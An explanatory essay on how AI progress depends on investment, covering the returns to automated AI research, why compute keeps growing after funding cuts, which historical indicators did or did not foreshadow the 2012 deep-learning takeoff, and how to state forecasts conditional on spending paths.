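If AI systems could do most AI research, progress might depend less on new funding. The main argument depends on the returns to research, r, defined so that doubling all the research done so far makes AI software 2^r times as efficient. If r is above 1, each round of improvements lets the same chips run enough extra AI researchers to make the next round faster, whereas below 1 the process gradually slows down. According to Epoch AI, some estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

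Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that there is a good chance compute limits won't prevent such an acceleration. Ho leans the other way, because the estimates of r ignore how much past progress came from larger training runs. He still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year. Having to divide up work and combine the results could also hold back millions of AI researchers, even very capable ones, according to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

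Using AI to do research also costs money. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. At first, then, automation moves spending from salaries to computing and may increase total spending.

Progress would depend less on funding if AI systems could do AI research themselves. In the 1970s a laboratory that lost its grant usually lost its researchers, but a company that has already bought its chips could keep running AI systems as researchers after investors stop paying for more chips, as long as it can afford electricity and staff. The formula of Whitfill and colleagues rules this case out by assumption, so it applies only until AI research can speed up without more hardware.

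### The delay between a funding cut and its effects

A fall in investment doesn't quickly reduce the amount of compute in the world, because existing chips keep working. Suppose the chips bought last year can do 100 units of computing, and each year's purchases had 2.5 times the capacity of the previous year's. All the chips bought so far can then do about 167 units. The table shows how much compute would be available a year later.

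| Spending on chips next year | New computing | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing as before | 250 | 417 | 2.5-fold |
| Stays flat | 149 | 316 | 1.9-fold |
| Falls by half | 75 | 241 | 1.4-fold |
| Stops completely | 0 | 167 | None |

Even if companies spent half as much, total computing power would grow by more than 40%. Retiring old chips would change little, since chips more than five years old would provide only about 1% of the total.

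Construction adds a further delay. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If companies responded to the market fall of autumn 2026 by cutting their 2027 budgets, the effect on capacity would appear mostly in 2028 and 2029. That lag would still be shorter than the five to ten years Hendler suggested for the cuts of the 1970s.

Research could suffer before total spending falls. A laboratory short of cash has good reason to keep serving paying customers and cut its experiments, which earn nothing that year. The first sign of a funding problem might therefore be fewer or smaller training runs while data centres are still opening.

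Larger projects also make investors more cautious. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that when a project costs hundreds of billions of dollars and its returns are uncertain, investors will build part of it, see what it earns and decide whether to continue. Larger projects also take longer to build, so investors wait longer to see the results of each decision. Compute growth could therefore slow even if nobody lost confidence in AI.

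### Which indicators pointed to 2012?

A forecaster in 2011 could not have predicted the date of the field's takeoff from the number of researchers, total funding, money per project or price-performance.

Growth in the number of researchers had already been a misleading sign of a takeoff. Membership of SIGART almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, as Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM, but no takeoff followed. AAAI grew quickly in the early 1980s, shortly before the worst downturn in the field's history. Papers and enrolments grew in the decade before 2012, but they had been growing for years, so their growth didn't indicate when a takeoff would come.

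Total funding was no better a predictor of the takeoff. Federal AI spending grew 2.6-fold between 1984 and 1988 without leading to one, and public funding hardly changed just before 2012. According to figures AI Impacts collected, the NSF division that funds most of the agency's AI research received $163 million in 2010, $169 million in 2011 and $177 million in 2012. The NSF's wider computing budget rose by 47% in 2012, but the AI division received almost none of the increase, so anyone who predicted a takeoff from it would have been right by luck. The number of investments in AI startups rose from 160 in 2012 to 658 in 2016, but most of that growth came too late to give any warning.

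Spending per project was a misleading indicator of when AI would take off. Strategic Computing had spent millions on single projects, while the network that won the 2012 image contest ran on two cheap graphics cards. The takeoff began when an important experiment became cheap. Large budgets for single projects came later and are a better indicator of how AI grew after 2017.

The price-performance of computing is the best guide, because it explains why the experiment became affordable. But it improves steadily, so forecasters can't use it to date a takeoff unless they also know how much computing is enough. Sejnowski and Moravec both used the brain as their standard and got dates of 2015 and the 2020s, respectively. Moravec also thought in 1998 that AI's "spring thaw" had already come, because the power available to AI programs had been doubling every year since 1990. He was right about the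 cause, but the takeoff came about 14 years later.

The price of training the photograph network, which fell about a hundredfold between 1989 and 1999, would have been the most useful figure, but a forecaster would have had to know in advance to watch that experiment. Technical results were a more practical warning sign. By 2010, neural networks had matched Microsoft's speech system and set records at reading digits, both on modest budgets.

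### How to state a forecast that depends on investment

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives imprecision as the first problem with old long-range forecasts, which were often stated too vaguely to judge. A forecast that depends on investment needs a measurable capability, a date and a spending path. It should also specify the type of spending, because the cost of the largest training run, a laboratory's total computing bill and the capital spending of four technology companies can move in different directions.

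The forecaster then estimates the chance of success on each path and weights it by how likely the path is:

overall chance = sum of (chance of each path × chance of success on that path)

In this hypothetical example, the question is whether AI will pass a certain test by the end of 2030.

| Spending on the largest training runs from 2027 | Chance of this path | Chance of success on this path | Contribution |
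|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 3.5-fold a year | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| Stays flat | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Falls by half, then stays flat | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **58%** |

If the large companies then announce deep cuts, the forecaster might change the chances of the three paths to 10%, 50% and 40%. The overall chance would fall to 48%, even though the forecaster's view of the technology hadn't changed. Whitfill and colleagues offer an online tool that turns any spending path into a forecast of METR's time horizon.

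This format also makes it easier to learn from mistakes. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year and AI still fails the test in 2030, the forecaster was probably too optimistic about the technology. If spending falls by half, the same failure is much weaker evidence about the technology, because the forecast gave success only a 40% chance in that case.
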